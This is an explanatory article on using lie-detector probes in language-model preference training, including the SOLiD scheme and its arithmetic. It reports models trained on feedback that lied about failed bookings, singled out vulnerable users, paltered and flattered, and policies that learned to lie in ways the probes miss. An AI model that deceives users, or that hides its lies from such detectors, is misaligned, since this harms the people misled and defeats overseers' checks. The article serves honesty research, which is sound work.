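# Preference training with lie detectors: when it makes language models honest and when it only makes their lies undetected

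## Why preference training can reward lying, and what a lie detector is

Preference training is a stage in building a language model that makes it more likely to write the kind of response raters prefer when they compare several. In machine learning, a lie detector is a classifier that scores how likely a response is to be deceptive, usually from the model's internal activity rather than from the text. Since 2024, several groups have used a detector's score to help decide which responses to reward in preference training. Some of the resulting models were honest, but others still deceived in ways the detector missed.

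### How preference training works

The data come in pairs. Two responses answer the same prompt, and a rater, who may be a person or another program, marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Raters are not consistent, so the standard theory treats each choice as a random draw whose odds depend on hidden scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, each response has a score R, and

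P(A chosen over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

A response's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%.

Developers then use the formula to infer scores from the raters' recorded choices. They train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number r. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The reward model can then score responses that no rater saw, and it reproduces any patterns in the raters' choices, including mistaken ones.

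Last comes the model that developers actually want to improve, which the literature calls the policy. Training looks for a policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model the policy started from. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are people.

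*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compares two training algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It is on-policy, meaning it trains on the policy's current samples. DPO uses no separate reward model and adjusts the policy to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. It is off-policy because it never samples from the policy during training.

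### How a lie earns a reward

These formulas have no term for truth, so whether a response is true affects training only to the extent that the raters can tell and care.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the consequence for one kind of untruth, agreement with a user's false belief. They divide the possible responses to a prompt into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. When optimization is weak, training makes agreement more common if the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones. This difference in scores comes from raters' comparisons between the two types of response. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them over correcting responses are positive. Agreeing responses can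 be preferred in most comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

They also measured how often the condition holds. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer or contested the model's answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling many responses and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so this selection favored honesty on most prompts.

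*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports outright lies, a more serious failing than agreement. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. (Their algorithm uses single ratings where DPO uses pairs, but they expect other methods to produce the same effect.) In one environment the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error, but the user could see neither the attempt nor the error. Users tended to rate a reply badly if it mentioned the failure. Within a few rounds the model was telling users that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, or carried on as though it had never tried to book. In another environment only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement,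 and the model learned to identify them by cues in their background while treating everyone else properly. Using a second language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but in some runs subtler manipulation replaced the crude kind. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues claim that the simulations are realistic only for a minority of real users.

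A study with human raters from the same year has held up less well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long story or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more answers even though the answers were no more often correct, and they more often judged wrong answers to be right. Many later papers cite this as evidence that ordinary training practice can produce deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The policy received a version cut so short that in 86–88% of examples it did not contain enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer base model, RLHF raised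 accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters. In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, the original researchers argue that people short of time cannot check every answer against a long article either, so a reward model without the story imitates real supervision.

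The reply has a point, but it supports only a narrower claim than the original. A policy that usually cannot find the right answer will learn to sound right, but that is poor evidence about pipelines where the policy can find the right answer and is rewarded for giving it. The remaining claim is that training rewards lying when the grader lacks the information that would expose the lie, and Chandna and colleagues accept this themselves.

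The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by giving the policy the facts. An assistant in a simulated shop sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF for customer satisfaction and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the table had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these changed much less than its claims did. The training seems mainly to have weakened the link between what the model believed and what it said.

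### True, believed, or consistent with the context

That result depends on distinguishing three properties that the word "honest" tends to blur together. A response can be true, it can match what the model believes, and it can agree with the model's context, which is the text before the response in the conversation. Usually a response has all three properties or none, but it can easily have only some of them. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is mistaken rather than lying, because it believes what it says. If a developer's instructions give the wrong opening hours for a shop and the model gives the right ones, the response is true but contradicts its context.

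Belief is the hard part to measure. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) call a statement a lie when the model asserts what it believes to be false, and they define its belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. On this definition, "I do not know the answer" can be a lie from one model and honest from another, even when the conversations are identical. The definition also complicates research that deliberately trains models to lie. Al Zami and colleagues cite a finding that such models often do not hold the belief they are supposed to be denying.

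Cundy and Gleave call a response deceptive when the preceding context directly contradicts it, whatever the model believes. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, the instructions to an entertainment app's assistant include an internal log saying that the app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users on 1 September. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. One response reports the incident and the other denies it. Anyone who has the instructions can check which response is deceptive, and this makes large experiments possible. But "honest" in those experiments only means that a response doesn't contradict the context. The log is invented, so the experiments don't test whether a response is true of the real world, and they don't test what the model believes.

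Some deception fits none of these definitions because the speaker says only things that are true, that they believe and that are in the file. Liang and colleagues found that RLHF also increased paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the risk. They estimated by regression that each instance harmed the customer's outcome nearly twice as much after RLHF as before.

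### What a linear probe reads

Most of the detectors in this research are linear probes, which are among the simplest classifiers. To build theirs, Cundy and Gleave run a prompt and a finished response through the model. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding to it. Cundy and Gleave take this vector, h, at the middle layer and the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole response.

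They do this for 5% of the dataset, for which they assume that expensive, reliable labellers have marked every response as truthful or deceptive. Then they fit a logistic regression,

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h. The fitting procedure rescales the numbers, then chooses w and b so that deceptive examples score near 1 and truthful ones near 0, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not simply memorize its examples. The language model itself stays as it was. Scoring a new response afterwards costs one multiplication and addition per number.

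The developer picks a threshold and flags every response that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive responses that are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful responses that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 200 deceptive and 800 truthful.

| TPR | FPR | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Truthful responses flagged | Flags that are lies |
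|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.1% | 136 | 64 | about 1 | 99% |
| 91% | 1% | 182 | 18 | 8 | 96% |
| 90% | 30% | 180 | 20 | 240 | 43% |

The first two rows show one detector at two thresholds, with approximately the rates that Cundy and Gleave report for theirs. The third row shows a worse detector, which catches as many lies as the one in the second row but is far less useful because most of the responses it flags are truthful. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found false positive rates above 30% at this TPR in Qwen models, with a detector trained on a different dataset. A detector's usefulness also depends on how many of the responses are lies. If only 10 of the 1,000 were lies, the detector in the second row would flag about nine of them along with ten truthful responses.

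In the second row the detector misses 9% of the lies, but undetected deception is 1.8% of all responses. Studies of trained policies usually report the second figure, which depends as much on how often the policy lies as on how good the detector is.

The AUC, a measure that needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly picked deceptive response scores above a randomly picked truthful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank truthful responses as more deceptive. The AUC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because a developer who tolerates few false alarms has to set the threshold at the extreme end of the scores, where the result depends on a few examples. Cundy and Gleave set their thresholds on about 300 held-out responses, half of them presumably truthful, so an FPR of 1% amounts to one or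 two responses, and the threshold is easy to get wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a replication of a well-known 2025 probe, whose developers had reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. The replication revealed a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and after correction the TPR was 73.2%.

### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Deception probes are close to perfect on data like their training data, but they can do much worse on unfamiliar data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached an AUC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.722 on two unfamiliar datasets pooled together. Nearly every probe stayed above 0.95 on one of these datasets, while none exceeded 0.706 on the other. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical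 and only the instructions before them differed. A probe can do well on such data by detecting the instruction to lie. In the harder dataset, the lie was in the content of the answer. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the harder dataset.

Al Zami and colleagues used a more demanding benchmark, Liars' Bench, which collects lies that the tested models produced themselves. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, standard probes are near chance on most of its datasets. They do worst on a set in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. On that set, the benchmark's own probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, has an AUC of 0.12. A similar probe at a deeper layer has a high AUC on those lies but still flags none of them at the 1% threshold. Al Zami and colleagues also built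 their own detectors, which don't use labelled lies. But when they set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

One problem is that a probe will use any feature that separates its training examples, whether or not that feature is deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that changes of style alone could make probes less reliable. Training on a variety of styles brought the average AUC on new styles back to between 0.979 and 0.983, and Kumar concludes that the fault lay in narrow training data rather than the linear probe itself. The same fix may not carry over to new kinds of lie, because the developer would have to know in advance what to vary.

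Preference training is a harder test for a lie detector than any of these benchmarks, because the lies may change in response to the detector. If training penalizes flagged lies, a policy can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying in a way that scores below the threshold. In the labelling scheme that Cundy and Gleave study, low-cost raters still prefer an unflagged lie to a truthful answer, so a policy whose lies go unflagged earns the most reward. Whether the penalty makes the model honest or only makes its lies undetected therefore depends on which way of avoiding it the policy learns.

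## Ways to put a detector's score into training

A policy can learn to lie in ways a detector misses only if training gives it some information about what the detector misses. How much information it gets depends on how developers use the detector's score. They can subtract the score from the reward, consult it when they label the preference data, or add it to the training loss and differentiate through the detector.

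### What the policy can learn about the detector

The penalty is the simplest method to write down. If r is the reward model's score for a response and s is the detector's, the policy trains on

r − λs,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The detector scores every response that the policy samples during training. Suppose the policy samples eight responses to one prompt, and two of them are lies that the reward model likes equally. The detector gives one lie a score of 0.9 and the other 0.2. The lie that scored 0.2 earns more, so GRPO favours it over the other. This can happen many thousands of times in a training run, and it can happen with lies that no dataset contained, because the policy wrote them itself. But the policy receives only one number for a whole response, and nothing shows which part of the response produced it.

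A probe reads activations, so the developer also has to decide which model's activations it will read. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations in *Features as Rewards*. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to deal with factual claims it had probably made up. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained (the policy) had to maintain, retract or correct it, and a second probe graded the retraction or correction. The reward was that grade multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic. During training, the grading probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could change its grade only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations alone.

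Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinated claims, but by their breakdown only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the policy hallucinating less by default. The other 48 came from retractions and corrections the policy made while the probes ran alongside it. The experiment shows that probe scores can work as a reward, but because hallucinating is different from lying, it gives little evidence about how a policy behaves when it knows the truth and lying would earn more reward.

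Differentiating through the probe gives away far more. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned a small model with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h),

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss and p(h) is a frozen probe's estimate, from the activations h, that the text is toxic. (They tested toxicity only, with one random seed.) Training computes how the loss changes as the activations change. For a probe of the form p = σ(w · h + b), the derivative with respect to h is p(1 − p)w, which is the probe's own weight vector multiplied by a number. Every update therefore pushes the activations directly away from the direction that the probe reads. The model need not write anything different to lower the penalty, because it can represent the same content in another way.

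When the score goes into the labels, the detector is used only before reinforcement learning or DPO begins. It scores the responses in a fixed dataset, and its scores influence which response in each pair is labelled as chosen. DPO trains the policy directly on those labels, while GRPO uses rewards from a reward model trained on them. The detector never scores anything the policy writes, so the policy can learn which lies the detector misses only if the dataset contains such lies and the labels favour them often enough to form a pattern.

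Hollinsworth and colleagues use the detector only for labelling because, they note, models can learn to obfuscate when a deception probe sits directly in the reinforcement-learning loop, though enough KL regularization or a heavy enough penalty prevents it. They say that labelling avoids the problem, but it would be safer to say that labelling reduces it, because some of Cundy and Gleave's policies learned to evade a detector that had influenced only the labels.

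Methods also differ in how much the detector determines the labels. In a second method, Wehner and Fritz had the model write five responses to each prompt, then marked the one with the lowest probe score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected, so the probe's scores alone determine every label. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, the probe only determines which labeller judges a response, and chance also affects the outcome.

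### A sycophancy penalty tested by selection

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a penalty against feedback sycophancy, in which a model comments more warmly on a poem if the user claims to like it and more coldly if the user claims to dislike it.

Their probe reads the reward model's activations while that model evaluates a response written by a different model. It can detect only whether the reward model represents the text as sycophantic, not what the model that wrote it believes.

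Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. The first hundred were opinion questions about language research, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. Trained on those alone, the probe gave any agreement a high score, so using it in training would have penalized a model for agreeing that the Earth is round. They then added a hundred questions about film reviews, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The rest were open-ended questions and comments on poems. They tried every layer and chose layer 16, where the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave sycophantic answers higher scores on a set of political questions outside its training data.

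For the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman dropped the σ from the trained probe's formula, which left a score S that is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. They then defined a surrogate reward,

R̂ = R − λS,

where R is the ordinary reward. Since S can be negative, a response that the probe considers clearly independent of the user's opinion gets a bonus.

The weight λ needs some care, because rewards and probe scores come in arbitrary units. What matters when responses compete is how much each quantity varies among responses to the same prompt. Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set and calculated the standard deviation of R and of S over the 32. They averaged each over the poems and chose λ so that

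λ × average σ_S = 0.75 × average σ_R.

If rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and probe scores had one of 4, λ would be 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.375. A comment one standard deviation more sycophantic than another would then need a reward about three quarters of a standard deviation higher to outscore it. The ordinary reward counts for more than the probe under this rule, but the probe can still decide between comments with similar rewards.

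The experiment applied the surrogate reward through best-of-N selection. OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, wrote N comments on a poem, with N up to 32, and the comment with the highest surrogate reward became the answer. A larger N means stronger optimization because the answer is chosen from more comments.

Papadatos and Freedman measured sycophancy by asking a model to comment on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The positivity gap is the share of poems that got more positive comments when the user liked them than when the user gave no opinion, minus the share that got more positive comments when the user disliked them than when the user gave no opinion. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion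 and 100 points for one that follows it completely. Starling-LM, an open chat model, had shares of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. In a check on 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

The main test covered 300 poems and used UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and synthetic preferences. As N rose, selecting by UltraRM's own reward widened the positivity gap, while selecting by the surrogate reward narrowed it. A smaller test on 100 poems used another reward model, Starling-RM, which lacked the fault the penalty was meant to correct. Its own reward already narrowed the gap, and the surrogate narrowed it further.

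Neither test updated the language model's weights. OpenChat-3.5 wrote the same mixture of comments regardless of the probe's scores, which only influenced which comment was selected. Selecting the best of 32 samples can make a response at most 32 times as likely as it was before. If the model would write a certain kind of undetected flattery once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-32 will produce it at most about once in 3,000. Training has no such limit, because each rewarded response makes similar ones more common in the next round of samples. Wehner and Fritz cite the result as evidence about penalizing probe predictions during training, but Papadatos and Freedman trained only the probe. Their experiment shows that the penalty is useful for ranking a fixed model's responses, but they did not test whether a model would adapt to the penalty.

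### SOLiD: sending suspected lies to better labellers

Cundy and Gleave trained policies using a lie detector in the labelling process. Their scheme, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), uses the detector to decide which responses experts see. As Hollinsworth and colleagues explain, having a trusted expert check every response is far too expensive at the scale of modern training. Cheaper labellers can handle the volume, but a plausible lie may fool them.

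A developer could adopt SOLiD without meaning to. Cundy and Gleave point out that telling labellers when a detector flags a response as deceptive amounts to the same scheme. The labellers examine flagged responses closely and trust the rest, so the same people fill both of SOLiD's roles.

The data come from DolusChat, which Cundy and Gleave generated with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example gives the assistant some harmless information and one fact it has reason to hide. In one example, focus groups have found a company's AI insensitive and prone to stereotypes, and a manager preparing for a board meeting asks how the project is going. The truthful response describes the problem, while the deceptive one claims groundbreaking progress. The lies in the dataset range from exaggeration to fabrication, and the people asking differ in seniority.

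Cundy and Gleave fitted the probe on 2,925 examples and chose its threshold on another 325, together the 5% with expert labels. They kept 3,250 examples for the final evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training. The original model, whose activations the probe reads, was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most runs.

The probe first scores both responses in each of the 58,500 pairs. If it flags a response, an expert labels it; otherwise a cheap labeller does. At this stage, a program simulates both kinds of labeller. It assigns rewards by a fixed rule, based on which response is already known to be the lie. The table gives the rule for SOLiD and for a cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer.

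| Response | Reward in SOLiD | Reward in SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, not flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Truthful, not flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Truthful, flagged | 1 | −1 |
| Lie, flagged | −1 | −1 |

In SOLiD, a truthful response gets a reward of 1 whether or not the probe flags it, because the expert recognizes it as truthful. A lie gets a higher reward than a truthful response if the probe misses it and a much lower one if the probe catches it.

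The program then draws the chosen response in each pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula. When the lie has escaped the probe, the chance that it wins is

e² / (e² + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73%.

When the probe has flagged the lie, the chance is

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 12%.

Cundy and Gleave report 5% for the flagged lie, but their own formula and rewards give 12%, which is also the figure Hollinsworth and colleagues report using the same rewards. Getting 5% would require a reward difference of about three points. That is the difference between the rewards for a flagged and an unflagged lie, which may explain the error.

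The two chances determine how often the labels favour lying overall. If the probe catches a share t of the lies, the lie wins in

73% × (1 − t) + 12% × t

of the pairs. With no detector, lies would win 73% of the time. With a TPR of 80%, they win about 24% of the time, and the truth has a majority once the TPR passes about 38%. The labels therefore contain two lessons that pull in different directions. Telling the truth usually wins, but a lie that the probe misses still beats the truth nearly three times out of four.

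The second lesson is harder to learn. To exploit the detector's mistakes, a reward model has to learn from the prompts and responses what the missed lies have in common. At a TPR of 80%, the probe misses about 11,700 of the 58,500 lies, and nothing in the preference data marks them. The random draw also lets some flagged lies win their comparisons, so only about 60% of the winning lies had escaped the probe. As the TPR rises, there are fewer missed lies to learn from, about 585 at 99%.

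Training starts with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which produces the reference model. At a TPR of 80%, nearly a quarter of those responses are lies, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model trained partly on lies. DPO or GRPO follows the fine-tuning. For GRPO, Cundy and Gleave add a few hundred truncated or nonsensical responses with a reward of −5 to the reward model's training data, so that the policy cannot score well by writing gibberish.

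Some runs used a reward model trained on the rewards in the table instead of on the random choices. Those rewards showed directly which lies the probe had flagged. This imitated a more capable reward model, which would need fewer examples to find the same pattern.

The labelling rule leaves out much of real preference training. Every comparison pairs a lie with a truthful response, whereas real data mostly pair responses at random. Each response also goes to its own labeller, although labellers normally compare two responses side by side. The most important omission may be answer quality. Developers need cheap labellers because those labellers can tell a good honest answer from a poor one, but DolusChat has no measure of quality. In these experiments the cheap labellers contribute only a preference for lies, so a real developer could do better by training on the expert labels alone. Cundy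 and Gleave acknowledge this. Their set-up is useful for studying how a policy responds to an incentive to lie, but its deception rates are not forecasts for a commercial model.

### SOLiD-Defer: trusting the detector's flags

SOLiD can still need many expert labels. Cundy and Gleave consider about 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, and a probe with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The probe flags 48,000 lies and 600 truthful responses, and an expert has to read all 48,600. SOLiD-Defer removes this step by immediately giving every flagged response −1, so experts label only the data that train the probe.

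A false alarm in SOLiD wastes an expert's time but leaves the reward unchanged, whereas in SOLiD-Defer it puts an error into the labels. If the SOLiD-Defer probe flags a truthful response and misses the lie paired with it, the lie's reward lead grows from one point to three, and its chance of being preferred rises from 73% to 95%. If the probe flags both responses, the truthful one is preferred only half the time, compared with 88% in SOLiD.

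False alarms also reveal more about the detector. In SOLiD, the labels depend on the detector only when a response is a lie. In SOLiD-Defer, they also depend on which honest responses it flags. Cundy and Gleave describe the extreme case of a probe that catches every lie but also flags many truthful responses. No lie earns a high reward, so the best policy tells the truth in ways that avoid setting off the probe. How much harm this does in practice depends on the false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that SOLiD-Defer left about as little undetected deception as SOLiD at high true positive rates.

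### Whether the detector saves labels

A developer with a limited number of expert labels could do without a detector and have experts check responses at random. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches. Let f be the share of responses that are lies, n_train the number of lies needed to train the probe, and n_total the number of responses. SOLiD then uses

n_train / f + n_total × [TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)]

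expert labels. The first term is the number of responses that experts must read, on average, to find enough lies for the probe. The second is the number that the probe flags afterwards.

Cundy and Gleave then calculate the average reward for a lie. In SOLiD, the experts catch a share of lies equal to the TPR, and a caught lie gets a reward of −1 instead of 2, so the average is 2 − 3 × TPR. At a TPR of 80% this is −0.4, below the reward of 1 for a truthful response. With random checks, the experts catch a share of lies equal to the share of responses they read, so the average is 2 − 3 × (labels / n_total).

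The table applies these formulas to the three cases Cundy and Gleave consider. Each case has 120,000 responses and a TPR of 80%, and the random checks use as many labels as SOLiD would.

| Share of lies | Lies to train the probe | FPR | Expert labels | Average reward for a lie under random checks | Value printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | 0.64 | −0.29 |
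| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | 1.55 | 1.475 |

The printed values do not follow from the paper's equation. Correcting them does not change its conclusions, because each corrected value is on the same side of 1 as the printed one. With the larger training set, random checks make lying less rewarding than telling the truth, so the detector is unnecessary. The margin is much smaller than the printed value of 0.24 suggests, however, because the corrected value is 0.98, which makes the two almost equally rewarding. With the smaller training set, lying is still more rewarding under random checks, and only SOLiD makes telling the truth more rewarding.

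Most of the 40,680 labels in that case go to training the probe rather than checking what it flags. When only one response in ten is a lie, experts must read about 30,000 responses to find 3,000 lies. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a developer may do better with a less accurate detector that needs fewer examples. The argument for such a detector is stronger with SOLiD-Defer, which needs labels only for the training examples. In the last case it would use 3,000 labels instead of 18,000, although the probe would then wrongly penalize about 5,400 truthful responses.

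The formula for random checks also implies that lying no longer raises the model's expected reward once experts read more than a third of the responses (40,000 here), however common lies are. SOLiD uses more labels than that in the first two cases. When half the responses are lies, as in DolusChat, random checking would need fewer labels and be harder to evade, because every way of lying is equally likely to be checked. The detector saves labels only if lies are fairly rare and the probe can learn from a few hundred of them.

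The same arithmetic suggests that if a policy could not change how it lied, a detector would need to catch only a third of lies to make the average lie worth less than the truth. Policies trained with GRPO could change how they lied, and in Cundy and Gleave's experiments they still lied in the great majority of their responses when the detector caught more than half of the lies in the dataset.

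## How accurate the detector must be

Cundy and Gleave repeated the same GRPO training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at different detector thresholds. When the detector caught more than about 90% of the lies in the dataset, the trained policies were mostly honest. When it caught less than about 70–75%, more than 85% of their responses were deceptive. On 100 test prompts, a policy trained with a true positive rate of 95% lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a rate of 57% lied in 93%.

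The original model lied in 22% of its responses, typically when the context described it as hacked and forced to lie, or when the lie was trivial. Training with the sensitive threshold therefore made the model more honest, while training with the lax one made it lie about four times as often as the original. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about this work, Cundy (2025) warns that developers could end up worse off than when they started, with a model that is still deceptive and has also learned to evade the detector.

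GPT-4o judged which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels in 91 of 100 cases. The 8% figure is about the size of the judge's error, so it is weak evidence of how much lying was left. Cundy and Gleave used at least two random seeds for each setting, which is enough to show a contrast between 8% and 93% but not to locate the change precisely. They report that policies turn deceptive at a TPR of 70–75% in the main text, but at around 60% for the same kind of policy in an appendix. The change happens somewhere between 60% and 90%, and the data do not narrow it much further.

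The detector was good throughout, with an AUC of 0.993. Its TPR rose from 35% (±5 points) to 99.8% as the permitted FPR increased from zero to 25%. A TPR above 99% required an FPR above 10%, which in SOLiD would send more than 5,850 of the 58,500 truthful responses to an expert for no benefit.

Cundy and Gleave could not test detectors with a TPR below about 50%, because even a threshold that flagged none of the truthful responses used to set it caught 50–60% of the lies. In their experiments, AUC was a poor guide to whether training would make a policy honest, since training with the same probe produced both honest and deceptive policies.

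### What the average lie earns

A missed lie scores 2 points and a caught one scores −1, so the average lie in the dataset scores 2 − 3 × TPR, while a truthful response scores 1. If the detector caught a policy's own lies as often as those in the dataset, telling the truth would score higher on average than lying at any TPR above one third, or above about 38% in the preference labels.

Policies trained at a TPR near 60% lied almost all the time, even though training should easily favor honesty at that level. The average lie gets a reward of 0.2, and the truthful response wins about 64% of the comparisons. The result makes sense only if the policies' lies were unlike the average lie in the dataset.

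How unlike they had to be can be worked out from the rewards. If a share u of the policy's own lies escape the detector, lying earns 3u − 1 on average, which beats the truth when u is above two thirds. To reach that level, the policy needs a kind of lie that is more common among the lies the detector misses than among those it catches. Call the ratio between those two frequencies k. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a lie of this kind escapes are k times the odds for lies in general, so lying pays when

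k × (1 − TPR) / TPR > 2, or k > 2 × TPR / (1 − TPR).

| TPR | Average reward for a lie | Missed lies among 58,500 | k at which lying breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1.00 | 39,000 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 23,400 | 3 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 17,550 | 4.7 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 11,700 | 8 |
| 90% | −0.70 | 5,850 | 18 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 2,925 | 38 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 585 | 198 |

At a TPR of 60%, a kind of lie breaks even if it is three times as common among missed lies as among caught ones. At 90%, it must be eighteen times as common, and there are a quarter as many missed lies to learn it from.

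Cundy and Gleave ran each training detector on responses from the policy it had helped to train, and found that the deceptive policies evaded detection with very high probability. The detector with a TPR of 57% caught more than half of the dataset's lies, but almost all of the responses from the policy trained with it scored below the threshold. For that policy, u was close to 1, so each lie was worth nearly 2 points under the labelling rule.

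The honest policies are harder to explain than the deceptive ones, because a missed lie is worth 2 points whether the TPR is 57% or 95%. If any kind of lie reliably escapes the detector, the policy with the highest reward under the labelling rule tells that lie every time. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their scheme never removes this incentive. The policies trained with a sensitive threshold were honest because training did not lead them to the lies that earn the most reward.

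### What the reward model learns about missed lies

Under GRPO, the reward model rewards a policy for evading the detector only to the extent that it has learned which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave measured how much of this one kind of reward model had learned.

This was the categorical reward model, which they trained on the true rewards instead of on the chosen and rejected labels. For each response, it estimates the probability of each possible reward (−5 for gibberish, −1, 1 or 2) and outputs the expected reward. They counted a response as correctly recognized if the output was within half a point of the true reward. The model's recall for a class is the share of responses in that class that it correctly recognizes. Recall for truthful responses was close to 100% at every TPR, but recall for missed lies was not. The last column below is the recall for missed lies multiplied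 by the share of lies that the detector misses.

| TPR | Recall for missed lies | Missed and recognized, as a share of all lies |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 70% | 28% |
| 70% | about 55% | 16.5% |
| 88% | about 35% | 4.2% |
| near 100% | near 0 | near 0 |

Cundy and Gleave give two reasons for the decline. As the TPR rises, the detector catches a larger majority of lies, so −1 is increasingly the better guess when the reward model can't distinguish caught lies from missed ones. There are also fewer missed lies to train it on. Recall for caught lies instead rises from about 80% at a TPR of 60% to nearly 100%.

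If the reward model assigns probability 1 to a response being a lie and probability p to the detector having missed it, the response scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. This exceeds the score of 1 for a truthful response when p is above two thirds. A missed lie counts as recognized only if it scores at least 1.5, which requires p to be at least five sixths. So even at a TPR of 88%, when lies were rarely rewarded, the reward model still scored about a third of the missed lies higher than a typical truthful response.

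Cundy and Gleave doubt that recall alone explains the results. When the TPR falls from 88% to 70%, recall for missed lies rises by about 60%, from 35% to 55%, but the policies trained with this reward model lie almost four times as often, in about 90% of their responses rather than about 25%.

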